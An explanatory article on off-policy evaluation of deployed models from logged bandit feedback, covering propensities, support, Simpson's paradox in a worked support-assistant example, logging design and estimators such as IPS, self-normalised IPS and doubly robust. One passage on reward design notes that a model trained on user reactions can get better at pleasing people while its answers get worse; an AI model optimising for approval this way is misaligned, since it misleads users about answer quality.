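# Off-policy learning from the logs of deployed models, and how its biases are corrected

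## What a log of past interactions shows and what it leaves out

Off-policy learning is the practice of evaluating or training one decision-making system with data that a different one produced. The data usually come from the log of a deployed model, such as one that places search advertisements, recommends clothes, suggests code or answers questions in a chat. A company that plans to replace the model may want to use this log to estimate how the replacement would perform. The usual alternative is a live experiment, or A/B test, in which some users get the new system while others keep the old one. Drawing on experience with Microsoft's Bing search engine, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that such a test typically takes a couple of months and requires a complete implementation of the change. A log already exists and costs little,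 but the old model's outputs determined what it contains.

### What one record holds

A record fit for off-policy learning has four fields. The context, x, is the information available when the system made its choice, such as the user's question or past behaviour. The action, a, is what the system did. The reward, r, is a number that represents the outcome, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The propensity, p, is the probability that the system would pick that action in that context. Unlike the other fields, the propensity also reflects what the system might have done instead.

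*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) presents a log of this kind from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion e-commerce platform. Each row gives features of the visitor (age, gender and past clicks, all scrambled), the item shown and its position on the page, whether the visitor clicked, and the probability that the system would show that item there. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) uses nearly the same record for a language model that picks from a list of options, and adds the list as a field. The reward in that case might be whether a support ticket had to be reopened.

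### Policies and their value

A policy, written π, is the rule by which a system picks its actions. It is usually probabilistic, and π(a | x) is the probability of action a in context x. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The logging policy, π₀, is the deployed policy whose actions the log records, so p = π₀(a | x). The target policy, π, is the one somebody wants to evaluate or train. Many papers call π₀ the behaviour policy and π the evaluation policy.

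The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if it were running:

V(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a)

Here Pr(x) is how often context x occurs, and q(x, a) is the average reward of action a in that context. ZOZOTOWN ran two policies side by side for a week in 2019, so Saito and colleagues could calculate both values directly from the clicks. In the campaign that covered all items, a policy that picked items at random had a value of 0.35%, and one that adapted to past clicks had a value of 0.50%. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate this value for a policy that has never run. The logging policy π₀ is not in the formula, but all the log's information about q comes from actions that π₀ chose.

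Data are on-policy if the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy if another policy did. The label depends on how the data are used. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, a model output counts as on-policy in the training round that generated it and as off-policy in any later round that reuses it, because the model has changed by then. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "off-policy" more broadly, for any text the current model did not write, including human demonstrations and the output of a stronger model.

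Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use "offline" only for learning from a dataset that is collected once and not added to during training. An off-policy learner, by contrast, may keep collecting data, with each new version adding its own experience to the pool. Learning from a deployed model's log is normally both off-policy and offline, because another policy made the choices and nobody can go back and try a different answer on the same user.

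### The outcome nobody observed

If an assistant gave a short answer, its log records how that answer fared, but not how a long answer would have fared with the same person at the same moment. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", whose player sees the payout only of the arm he pulled. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts an investor with a doctor. The investor can look up the next day's price of every stock, including those he did not buy, and so can judge any strategy he might have followed. The doctor sees only the result of the treatment the patient received. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, say such logs are hard to learn from because they are biased and incomplete. They over-represent the actions the old system chose most often and contain no feedback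 on actions it did not take.

Supervised learning avoids this problem because each training example carries the correct answer, so anyone can score any prediction against it, including predictions no system ever made. In Yuan's experiment, a small language model sorted 9,942 messages from bank customers, choosing for each message among ten options, only one of which was right. A label identifies the right option, and so does a logged success. But 2,593 of the model's choices were wrong, and the log of each one rules out a single option and leaves nine possible.

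In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to one prompt and people rank or compare them (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Large companies employ full-time annotators for this, and ChatGPT also occasionally shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). A comparison includes the alternative answer that a log lacks. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so neither benefits from an easier question. But a comparison doesn't give an absolute score, so the better of the two answers may still have failed to solve the problem. Annotators' judgements can also be inconsistent. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

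How much we can learn about a new policy π from a log depends on support, which requires the logging policy π₀ to sometimes take every action the new policy might take, in every context where it might take it (π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0). *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) calls this weak overlap. Its stronger version requires the logging policy to give every available action some chance, which makes the log usable for any target policy. A probability just above zero satisfies the definition but yields few records, so *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) sets the practical limit at actions that the logging policy has explored *sufficiently*.

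### A support assistant and 1,000 questions

A hypothetical example shows how misleading a log can be even when it has full support. A support assistant answers 1,000 questions, 500 easy and 500 hard. It gives short answers to 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and long answers to the rest. The reward is 1 if the answer solves the user's problem. The counts match the underlying success rates exactly, so chance plays no role.

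| Question | Answer | Propensity | Records | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short | .90 | 450 | 360 | .80 |
| Easy | Long | .10 | 50 | 45 | .90 |
| Hard | Short | .10 | 50 | 15 | .30 |
| Hard | Long | .90 | 450 | 180 | .40 |

Long answers succeed more often than short ones by ten percentage points on both easy and hard questions. But an analyst who averages the reward by length alone finds short answers far ahead, with 375 successes among 500 (.75) compared with 225 among 500 long answers (.45).

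The averages mislead because the short and long answers went to different mixes of questions. Nine tenths of the short answers went to easy questions, so their average is .9 × .80 + .1 × .30 = .75. Nine tenths of the long answers went to hard questions, so their average is .1 × .90 + .9 × .40 = .45. Easy and hard questions are equally common, so a policy that always gave long answers would have a value of .5 × .90 + .5 × .40 = .65, and one that always gave short answers would have a value of .5 × .80 + .5 × .30 = .55. The logging policy has a value of .60, so a team that switched to short answers because of their .75 average would lower its success rate by five points.

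Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Bottou and colleagues cite a real medical case in which a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment.

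The same paper reports that, in three hours of Bing traffic, the second advertisement on a page was clicked more often when the system rated the top advertisement as likely to attract clicks (7.5% against 6.2%). When the pages were split into two groups by the system's rating of the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups. The paper's most likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on everything. It treats the split figures as unreliable too, because another unrecorded variable might reverse the conclusion again.

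The support assistant's log is easier to learn from than the hospital's because it records question difficulty, and the assistant chose answer length at random among questions of the same difficulty. No hidden factor can therefore have caused long answers to go more often to users who were already more likely to have a good outcome. With only two kinds of question, comparing rows of the table gives the right answer. Real questions are free text and hardly ever repeat, so they can't be grouped into such a table, and estimators that use propensities are needed instead.

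Training can go wrong in the same way as averaging. Yuan notes that a common practice is to fine-tune the new model on the interactions that went well and discard the rest. In the example, 375 of the 600 successes are short answers. A model that learned only this overall preference would answer briefly 62.5% of the time whatever the question, for a value of about .59, slightly worse than the model it replaced. A model that also took difficulty into account would barely change. Of the 405 successes on easy questions, 360 are short, so it would answer easy questions briefly 89% of the time instead of 90%, and its value would be .602. The evidence against short answers is largely in the discarded failures, which include 90 of the 450 short answers to easy questions but only 5 of the 50 long ones.

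Yuan measured the loss of accuracy on the bank messages. After 5,000 logged interactions, training on successes alone reached 90.5% accuracy, a method that also learned from failures reached 93.1%, and training on full labels reached 94.6%. On a second task, recognising emotions in text, the logging model was wrong much more often. Training on successes alone reached 61.5% there, and the method that also learned from failures reached 82.7%. Yuan simulated the feedback from existing labels and trained the successes-only model only once per task, so the small gap on the bank messages is less certain than the large gap on emotions.

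### Three sources of error

The error in the example came from how the old policy chose its actions. Short answers looked good because the assistant used them mostly for easy questions. This error can be corrected if the propensities are known and the log has support. If the assistant had answered *every* easy question briefly, the .90 for long answers could not have been estimated from the log, however many records it held.

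Feedback in the log can be missing or selective because users decide whether to give it. Suppose an assistant solves the problem for 600 of 1,000 users. If 2% of those 600 leave a good rating and 10% of the other 400 leave a bad one, the log will contain 12 good ratings and 40 bad ones. The apparent success rate will be 23%, although the true rate is 60%. The assistant's propensities can't correct this bias because they give the probability that it chose an answer, not the probability that the user rated it.

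Real feedback is at least this sparse. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In the conversations analyzed in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied people often leave without saying so.

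The direction of the skew is harder to determine. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model whose raw feedback implied 34% quality, compared with a corrected estimate of 83%. By contrast, about three quarters of the ratings that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude left in October and November 2024 were positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which reports those ratings, warns that the people who leave them are self-selected and that the rates do not carry over to general traffic. An analyst therefore needs outside knowledge of who responds. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, the statistical models that lacked this knowledge misestimated quality by 22 to 33 percentage points.

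If the reward measures the wrong thing, the log is misleading even when every user responds and the assistant chooses its answers at random. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer he does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. A model trained on such reactions can get better at pleasing people while its answers get worse. If the support assistant's log counted a success whenever the user did not write back, it would count every user who gave up in frustration as a success.

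## What to record, and how much to randomise, while the old model is running

Known propensities and support both depend on how engineers set up the old model while it is running. Afterwards, they can't add variety to the log, and propensities are hard to reconstruct.

The correction uses the propensity p in the importance weight, w = π(a | x) / p, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates the target policy's value as the average of w × r over all records. If the old policy took an action one time in ten and the new one would always take it, each record of that action counts ten times, to make up for the nine missing from the log. If the recorded propensity is half the true value, the record counts twice as much as it should.

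### What to write down when the model acts

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value the decision used, as it stood at that moment |
| Candidates | The actions available for this request |
| Action | What the user received |
| Propensity | The probability of that action after all filters and re-rankers |
| Version and settings | Model version, temperature and other sampling settings |
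| Outcome | The reward, and the time window within which it counts |

In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system they built partly because of logging failures in earlier products. On the news site MSN, separate processes could update inputs such as browsing history, so a value looked up later might differ from the one the model had used. MSN's editors also locked some stories in place, overriding the model, and typical systems record only the editors' choice.

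An override does the most harm when the log records the final action with a propensity from an earlier stage. Suppose a length limit replaces a random half of the support assistant's long answers with short ones, but the log keeps the model's original propensities. Of the 500 hard questions, 275 get short answers, each logged with a propensity of .10 when the true propensity is .55. IPS would estimate the success rate of always answering briefly at 125%. Using the propensities after the limit would give the correct estimate of 55%.

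Some policies have no simple formula for the propensity. ZOZOTOWN's adaptive policy used Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible click rate for every item and shows the items with the highest draws. Saito and colleagues computed its propensities by simulating those draws many times, which required the parameters from when the policy ran. Sampling settings are also needed to compute propensities. If a model gives two answers probabilities of .73 and .27 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to .5 changes them to .88 and .12. This raises the rarer answer's largest possible weight from 3.7 to 8.4.

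Agarwal and colleagues note that "clickbait" can look better than articles whose rewards arrive later, because its clicks come quickly. To prevent this bias, their system holds every record for the same time window before training on it.

### An input missing from the log

Suppose the support assistant's log omits question type, and an analyst estimates the propensities by counting answers. The assistant gave 500 short answers and 500 long ones, so both propensities come out as .5 and every matching record gets a weight of 2. The IPS estimate is then 2 × 225 / 1,000 = .45 for always answering at length and 2 × 375 / 1,000 = .75 for always answering briefly. These estimates equal the naive averages, while the true values are .65 and .55.

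If the assistant had logged its actual propensities as it answered, the estimates would be right even though the log omitted question type. The 45 successful long answers with a propensity of .10 would count ten times each, and the 180 with a propensity of .90 would count 1.11 times each, giving an estimate of (450 + 200) / 1,000 = .65. The same correction would work if other inputs were missing, but the analyst still couldn't evaluate a policy that treats easy and hard questions differently, because that policy's probabilities depend on question type.

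### Models that always give their top answer

Many systems always take the action they rate highest. That action then has a propensity of 1 and every other action has a propensity of 0, so the log has no support for any policy that would choose differently. If the assistant had answered every easy question briefly and every hard one at length, 200 of its 500 long answers would have succeeded. IPS would estimate the value of always answering at length as 200 / 1,000 = .20, because it counts the missing long answers to easy questions as zero. Douglas and colleagues show that collecting more records reduces the random error of such an estimate but leaves this bias unchanged.

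A log recorded without randomisation can sometimes be used to train a new model even when it can't be used to evaluate one. Commercial translation systems usually output only their most probable translation, and Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested whether a system could learn from such a log. A German-to-English system trained on other kinds of text translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks. The researchers simulated user ratings by scoring each translation against a reference with BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a 100-point scale. Their best method improved the system by 2.0 points on new talks, compared with 2.1 points for learning from randomly sampled translations and 2.8 for tuning on the reference translations. On French news, the method gained 1.1 points out of a possible 2.8.

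Lawrence and colleagues argue that varied inputs replaced deliberate randomness. The same phrase is translated differently in different sentences, so the log contains several translations of it. This is plausible for translations, which share many parts, but varied inputs wouldn't help with an action the system never takes in any form. The method also relied on a model that predicted ratings for translations outside the log, and a version without one gained only 0.7 points on the talks. For estimating a system's quality rather than training it, they assumed that a small share of traffic would get randomly sampled translations.

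### Adding randomness

One remedy is to send a random slice of requests to a policy that chooses uniformly among the K available actions. ZOZOTOWN did this with about a tenth of its traffic. For its all-items campaign, Saito and colleagues report 1.37 million item displays under the random policy and 12.17 million under the adaptive one. The click rates were 0.35% and 0.50% respectively, so randomising lost about 2,000 clicks, or 3% of what the adaptive policy would have collected on all the traffic. The loss was small because every candidate was a real product. For a system that writes text, uniform choice makes sense only over a short list of acceptable answers.

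With epsilon mixing, the system chooses uniformly among the K actions with probability ε on every request, and otherwise takes its usual action. The usual action has a propensity of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other action has ε/K. A common mistake is to log the probability from the branch that ran, such as 1/K after a uniform draw. For a policy that never takes the usual action, this would shrink the IPS estimate to ε times its correct value, or a tenth of it if ε is 0.1.

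The smallest propensity falls quickly as the number of actions grows, as the table shows for 10% uniform exploration. The last column gives the number of times a particular action other than the usual one would appear.

| Actions (K) | Smallest propensity | Largest weight | Records per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .05 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 10 | .01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 80 | .00125 | 800 | 1,250 |
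| 10,000 | .00001 | 100,000 | 10 |

With 10,000 actions and a million records, a single lucky success can add 0.10 to a policy's estimated value. In Agarwal and colleagues' error bound, the number of records needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the smallest propensity, so ten times as many actions require ten times as much data. But one log can be used to compare many policies, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. They estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests.

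A model that assigns probabilities to its options can also sample from them. Users then see few poor answers, but an option the model wrongly rates near zero will hardly ever appear. Yuan combined this with uniform sampling, drawing 90% of choices from the model's own distribution and 10% uniformly from ten options, which kept every propensity at .01 or above. In the log of bank messages, 1,514 of the 2,593 wrong choices were options other than the model's favourite, so they appeared only because of the sampling. Yuan calculated that slightly more than half of these came from the uniform part.

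### Choosing where to explore

Uniform logging wastes most of its records if the policies worth evaluating all favour a few good actions. Douglas and colleagues (2026) calculate which logging policy minimises the error of an IPS estimate. Uniform logging protects best against the worst case when a team knows nothing about the rewards or the policies it will later evaluate, but most teams know something about both. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy spread its choices over the ten best. Logging 1,000 records with a policy that chose evenly among the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform logging. In that case, the predictions were good enough to identify mostly the same actions as the target policy.

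When a team knows both the target policy π and the average reward q(x, a) of each action in each context, the best logging probabilities are proportional to π(a | x) √q(x, a). Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy takes the first 10% of the time. The best logging policy takes it 25% of the time. It takes the more successful action more often than the target policy does because failures add nothing to the IPS sum, so the noise comes from the weights on successes. This logging policy gives an estimate at least as precise as running the target policy would, and earns at least as much reward while collecting the data. Errors in the predicted rewards can cancel this advantage, so the paper recommends pulling uncertain predictions towards the average for their context.

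Simpler designs come close to this optimum. One simulation had 100,000 actions and a target policy that used the best 200. Choosing evenly among roughly the 200 actions with the highest predicted reward gave about a fiftieth of the mean squared error of the best softmax policy, whose probabilities grow exponentially with predicted reward. Probabilities nearly proportional to predicted reward did almost as well, and with 100,000 records they did equally well. They also give every action with a positive predicted reward some chance of being chosen, so they are safer if the team may later want to evaluate a policy it hasn't yet thought of.

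According to the paper, exploring an action is certain to reduce the error if the action's propensity exceeds 1 / (q(x, a)(n Pr(x) + 1)), where n is the number of records. This means the log should be large enough to contain about one success for that action in that context. If the action succeeds 5% of the time and the context occurs 1,000 times, the threshold is about 2%. Exploring below the threshold may still help.

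### Replaying a uniform log

Uniform logging allows a simple form of evaluation. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested it on Yahoo's front page. The algorithm under evaluation goes through the logged visits in order and picks an article for each. The evaluator keeps a visit only if the pick matches the article the visitor saw. With K articles the chance of a match is always 1/K, so the kept visits are a fair sample and need no weights. The method also works for algorithms that keep learning as they run, which can learn from the outcome of each kept visit.

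The log covered about 40 million events over ten days in November 2009. There were 20 articles available at any time, so the matching kept about one visit in 20. The replayed click rates were very close to those of the same serving policy on live traffic, both for individual articles and for each day. This agreement required counting repeated views of one article by the same person as a single visit, since people may click less on a story they have already seen.

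Unlogged business rules complicated a second comparison, between algorithms that learned as they ran. Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page for a set period, which changed live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day. The factor was similar for all the algorithms, so replay was still useful for ranking them, but it was less reliable for predicting each one's live click rate.

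### Estimating propensities afterwards

Older logs often don't include propensities. Strehl, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, estimated them from how often the old system chose each action in a given context over the whole period. This can work even if the system never chose randomly, as long as its choices changed over time. If it always showed advertisement A on a page on Monday and B on Tuesday, with equal traffic, their method assigns each a propensity of .5. The visitors must be alike on both days, or differences between them will look like differences between the advertisements.

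Small propensities are the hardest to estimate accurately enough. Estimating a propensity of .02 as .01 doubles the record's weight, while estimating .20 as .19 raises it by only 5%. Strehl and colleagues therefore replaced any estimate below a threshold τ with τ. This makes rarely shown actions look worse than they are, but it prevents a few tiny estimates from making a poor policy look excellent.

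They tested the method on 64.7 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where articles had been chosen at random, so the true value of any policy was easy to calculate. From these visits they extracted a non-random log, as if a learning algorithm had chosen the articles, and estimated its propensities by regression. For a wide range of τ, the estimated value of a new policy was reasonably close to the truth. Assuming uniform propensities instead gave an estimated click rate 2.4 times that of random choice, when the true ratio was well below 2. The algorithm had shown popular articles more often than a uniform policy would, so their clicks received too much weight.

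A second test used a month of advertising data with 880,000 advertisements, 35 million training events and 19 million test events. With the threshold τ at .01, the estimated click rate was 1.93% for a policy trained on the weighted log and 1.54% for a random choice among advertisements already seen on the page. Raising τ to .05 lowered the estimates to 1.32% and 1.11%. The trained policy still had the higher estimate, but both estimates depended heavily on τ.

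The period over which propensities are estimated matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) imagine that one advertisement runs out of budget after the first day and another replaces it on the second. Counting over both days gives the second advertisement a propensity of .5, although it was certain to appear on day two. An evaluation on day two's data would then estimate the old policy's value at twice its true value. Recording the candidates for every request avoids this mistake.

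### Checking the propensities

*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a target policy's importance weights should average about 1 if the propensities are right and the log has support. Each action appears in the log with probability p and gets a weight of π/p, where π is the target policy's probability of choosing it. The p cancels, so the expected weight is the sum of the target policy's probabilities, which is 1. In the length-limit example, the weights average .5 for a policy that always answers at length and 3.3 for one that always answers briefly, so the error is obvious before anyone looks at a reward. With few records and very large weights, the average can also miss 1 by chance.

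The overall average weight doesn't reveal a missing input. When the support assistant's log omits question type and both propensities look like .5, the weights average 1 for either policy. If the analyst can recover question type for even a sample of the records, the mistake shows up, because the weights for always answering at length average .2 on easy questions and 1.8 on hard ones, instead of 1 on both. The check is therefore worth repeating within groups defined by variables such as date, language or model version, including variables that weren't used to estimate the propensities.

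If the team has kept the old model and its settings, it can also rerun the model on logged inputs and compare the resulting probabilities with the recorded ones. Agarwal and colleagues found the cause of a faulty model at MSN only after they could fully reproduce its live run.

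## Estimating from the log how a new model would have done

Applying inverse propensity scoring to the support assistant's log gives the correct value of .65 for always answering at length, instead of the naive estimate of .45. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) credits the method to a 1952 paper on sampling by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Pollsters make a similar correction when they give extra weight to answers from groups that seldom respond.

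### Why the weighted average is right

In symbols, the estimate from n records is

V_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

With Pr(x) and q(x, a) as before, the expected value of one term in the sum is

Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × q(x, a) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a) = V(π)

So the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible logs equals the true value. The two factors of π₀ cancel only where π₀ is above zero, which support guarantees, and only if the logged propensities are correct.

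The estimate for a model that always answers briefly again uses weights of 10 where the assistant seldom chose a brief answer and 1.11 where it usually did, which gives (360 × 1.11 + 15 × 10) / 1,000 = .55. This estimate and the .65 for long answers are exact only because the example's counts match the underlying rates. An estimate from a real log would be off by chance, and the proof doesn't show by how much.

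### What the weights cost

The usual measure of that miss is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated logs. For the always-long policy,

standard error = √[(average of w²r² − V²) / n] = √[(4.72 − .42) / 1,000] ≈ .066

If the team gave 1,000 users long answers, the standard error would be about 0.015. Matching that precision from the log would take about 19,000 logged records.

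Most of the noise comes from the 50 long answers to easy questions, each of which counts ten times. Effective sample size summarises this unevenness as (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 1,000² / 5,556, or 180. The 1,000 weighted records therefore carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. Effective sample size can't replace a standard error, because it depends only on the weights. The always-short policy has the same effective sample size but a standard error of only .041, because its large weights fall on hard questions, where short answers usually fail, and a failure adds nothing to the sum whatever its weight.

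The error of IPS rises steeply with the number of actions. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) simulated logs of 10,000 records and found that going from 10 actions to 5,000 multiplied the mean squared error of IPS (variance plus squared bias) by more than 300.

### Clipping can reverse a ranking

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. A floor on estimated propensities, such as Strehl and colleagues' threshold τ, has the same effect.

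With a cap of 5, the standard error for always answering at length falls from .066 to about .034. But the estimate for that policy also falls, from .65 to .425, while the estimate for always answering briefly falls only from .55 to .475, so the worse policy now looks better. This happens because clipping halves the contribution of the rarely tried actions, which was .45 for the long policy and .15 for the short one. Clipping therefore does the most harm to the estimate for a new policy that does well mainly through actions the old model rarely took.

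Bottou and colleagues bound the value lost to clipping. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping can remove at most 1 minus the mean clipped weight. With the cap of 5 that mean is .75, so the long policy's value lies between .425 and .675 and the short policy's between .475 and .725, before allowing for sampling noise. Each range contains the policy's true value, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the policies. The paper's own version sets weights above the limit to zero, which gives wider ranges here (.20 to .70 for the long policy and .40 to .90 for the short one). The paper uses the fifth-largest weight in the data as its limit.

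The paper calls this range the inner interval, and it calls the uncertainty from having a limited number of records the outer interval. The team can narrow a wide outer interval by collecting more data of the same kind. A wide inner interval means the old system explored too little, so the team should change how it randomises.

### Self-normalisation and baselines

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

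V_SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Self-normalised IPS, or SNIPS, divides the weighted sum of the rewards by the sum of the weights. If a log happens to contain too many heavily weighted records, both sums rise and much of the error cancels. For the always-long policy, the estimate stays at .65 and the standard error drops to about .031. The estimator has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and its estimates always stay within the range of the observed rewards.

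The ranking is still reversed after self-normalising the clipped weights. Clipping at 5 cuts the easy questions' share of the long policy's total weight from half to a third. Dividing by the smaller total then gives ⅓ × .90 + ⅔ × .40 = .567 for long answers, and the same arithmetic gives .633 for short ones.

Self-normalisation can also hide a faulty log. When the assistant's log recorded propensities from before a length limit was applied, IPS gave an impossible success rate of 125% for always answering briefly. Self-normalised IPS would give 38%, which looks plausible although the true rate is 55%. Bottou and colleagues warn of the same danger when the old system never took some actions in some situations. If it had answered every easy question briefly and every hard one at length, the self-normalised estimate for always answering at length would be 40%, the success rate on hard questions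 alone.

Gupta and colleagues instead subtract a constant β from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards:

V_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

Because the weights average 1, the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. The variance is smallest when β is the average of (w² − w)r divided by the average of (w² − w). For the always-long policy, this β is .89, close to the success rate of the 50 records with the largest weights. Most of those records then contribute little, and the standard error falls to about .026.

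On logs from ZOZOTOWN's men's campaign, IPS missed the true value by 12.8% on average, self-normalised IPS by 11.1% and the baseline-corrected estimate by 10.8%. The last two are too close to rank, since their errors had standard deviations of nearly four percentage points.

### Predicting the outcomes nobody observed

The direct method doesn't use propensities at all. An analyst fits a reward model r̂(x, a) to the log and averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

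V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the reward model. If the model ignores question type, it predicts the naive averages, .45 for long answers and .75 for short ones. The .45 has a standard error of about .022 and is nine standard errors from the truth. More data would shrink the standard error without removing the bias. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts normally fit the reward model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions the target policy would not take.

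The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighted records to correct its errors:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

With the same poor reward model, long answers score .45 above the prediction on easy questions and .05 below it on hard ones. The weights give each question type its correct share of one half, so the correction is .5 × .45 − .5 × .05 = .20. Adding this to the predicted .45 gives an estimate of .65, with a standard error of about .039.

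The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right. If the propensities are right, the correction removes the reward model's error on average. If the reward model is right, its errors on the log average zero for every kind of question, so the correction averages zero even when the weights are wrong. Suppose the analyst wrongly sets both propensities to .5 but uses a reward model that accounts for question type. Its predictions average .65 and the correction is zero, so the estimate is .65, the correct value. If the reward model also ignores question type, the correction is still zero but the predictions average .45, so the estimate is .45, which is too low.

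Dudík and colleagues prove a more general result. Let Δ be the reward model's error and δ = 1 − p/p̂ the relative error in the propensity, both for the action the target policy would take. The direct method's bias is the average of Δ, the IPS estimator's bias is, in absolute size, the average of qδ, and the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average of Δδ. If the reward model is off by .10 everywhere and δ is .20, the doubly robust estimate is off by .02.

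The table shows each estimator's result on the example, with approximate standard errors in brackets. The reward model does not use question type. The standard errors in the baseline and doubly robust rows are calculated as if the baseline and the reward model were fixed in advance.

| Estimator | Always long | Always short |
|---|---|---|
| True value | .65 | .55 |
| IPS | .65 (.066) | .55 (.041) |
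| IPS clipped at 5 | .425 (.034) | .475 (.024) |
| Clipped and self-normalised | .567 (.027) | .633 (.030) |
| Self-normalised IPS | .65 (.031) | .55 (.039) |
| Best constant baseline | .65 (.026) | .55 (.035) |
| Direct method | .45 (.022) | .75 (.019) |
| Doubly robust | .65 (.039) | .55 (.046) |

For the short policy, the doubly robust estimate is noisier than plain IPS. IPS is the special case of the doubly robust estimate in which the reward model always predicts zero. Short answers to hard questions succeed 30% of the time, so zero is a better guess for them than the reward model's .75. A poor reward model can therefore add noise even though it adds no bias.

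In practice, even simple reward models usually help. Dudík and colleagues made logs from nine classification datasets by choosing a random label for each example and revealing only whether it was right. They estimated a classifier's error rate 500 times per dataset. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller typical error than IPS on seven datasets, tied on one and was marginally worse on one. On a letter-recognition task with 26 labels, the typical error was .030 for doubly robust, .049 for IPS and .213 for the direct method. The direct method beat IPS on the two smallest datasets (336 and 214 examples), where the noise in IPS caused more error than the direct method's bias.

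Another experiment tested how well the estimators could recover the average number of visits to a web portal from a deliberately skewed sample of users. With a linear reward model, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was on average 13.6% lower than IPS's, and the reduction was largest for small samples.

### When a few weights are still too large

Even a perfect reward model would leave some noise, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. If the model predicted .90 for a long answer to an easy question, a failure would fall .90 below the prediction. It would subtract 9 from the sum with a weight of 10, and 900 with a weight of 1,000.

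Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) prove in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that when contexts rarely repeat and no reliable reward model is available, no estimator can beat IPS or the doubly robust estimator by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Any larger improvement must come from extra knowledge about rewards or actions.

Their own estimator, SWITCH, applies IPS or the doubly robust estimator to actions with weights up to a threshold, and uses the reward model's predictions alone for actions with larger weights. This limits the noise but makes the result depend on predictions for rarely tried actions. In the example, switching from IPS to the poor reward model above a weight of 5 would give estimates of .425 for long answers and .775 for short ones.

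They choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus the square of the largest bias the reward model could cause. In the example, the long policy would take the heavily weighted action on half the questions, so the largest possible bias is .5 and its square is .25. The variance of unclipped IPS is only .0043, so the rule would keep every weight.

On ten classification datasets, the doubly robust version of SWITCH had lower errors overall than the other estimators, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Its advantage grew with noisier rewards. On some datasets, the direct method was better with little data but fell behind as the log grew. SWITCH did well with both small and large logs, so an analyst didn't have to know in advance whether a log was small enough to favor the direct method.

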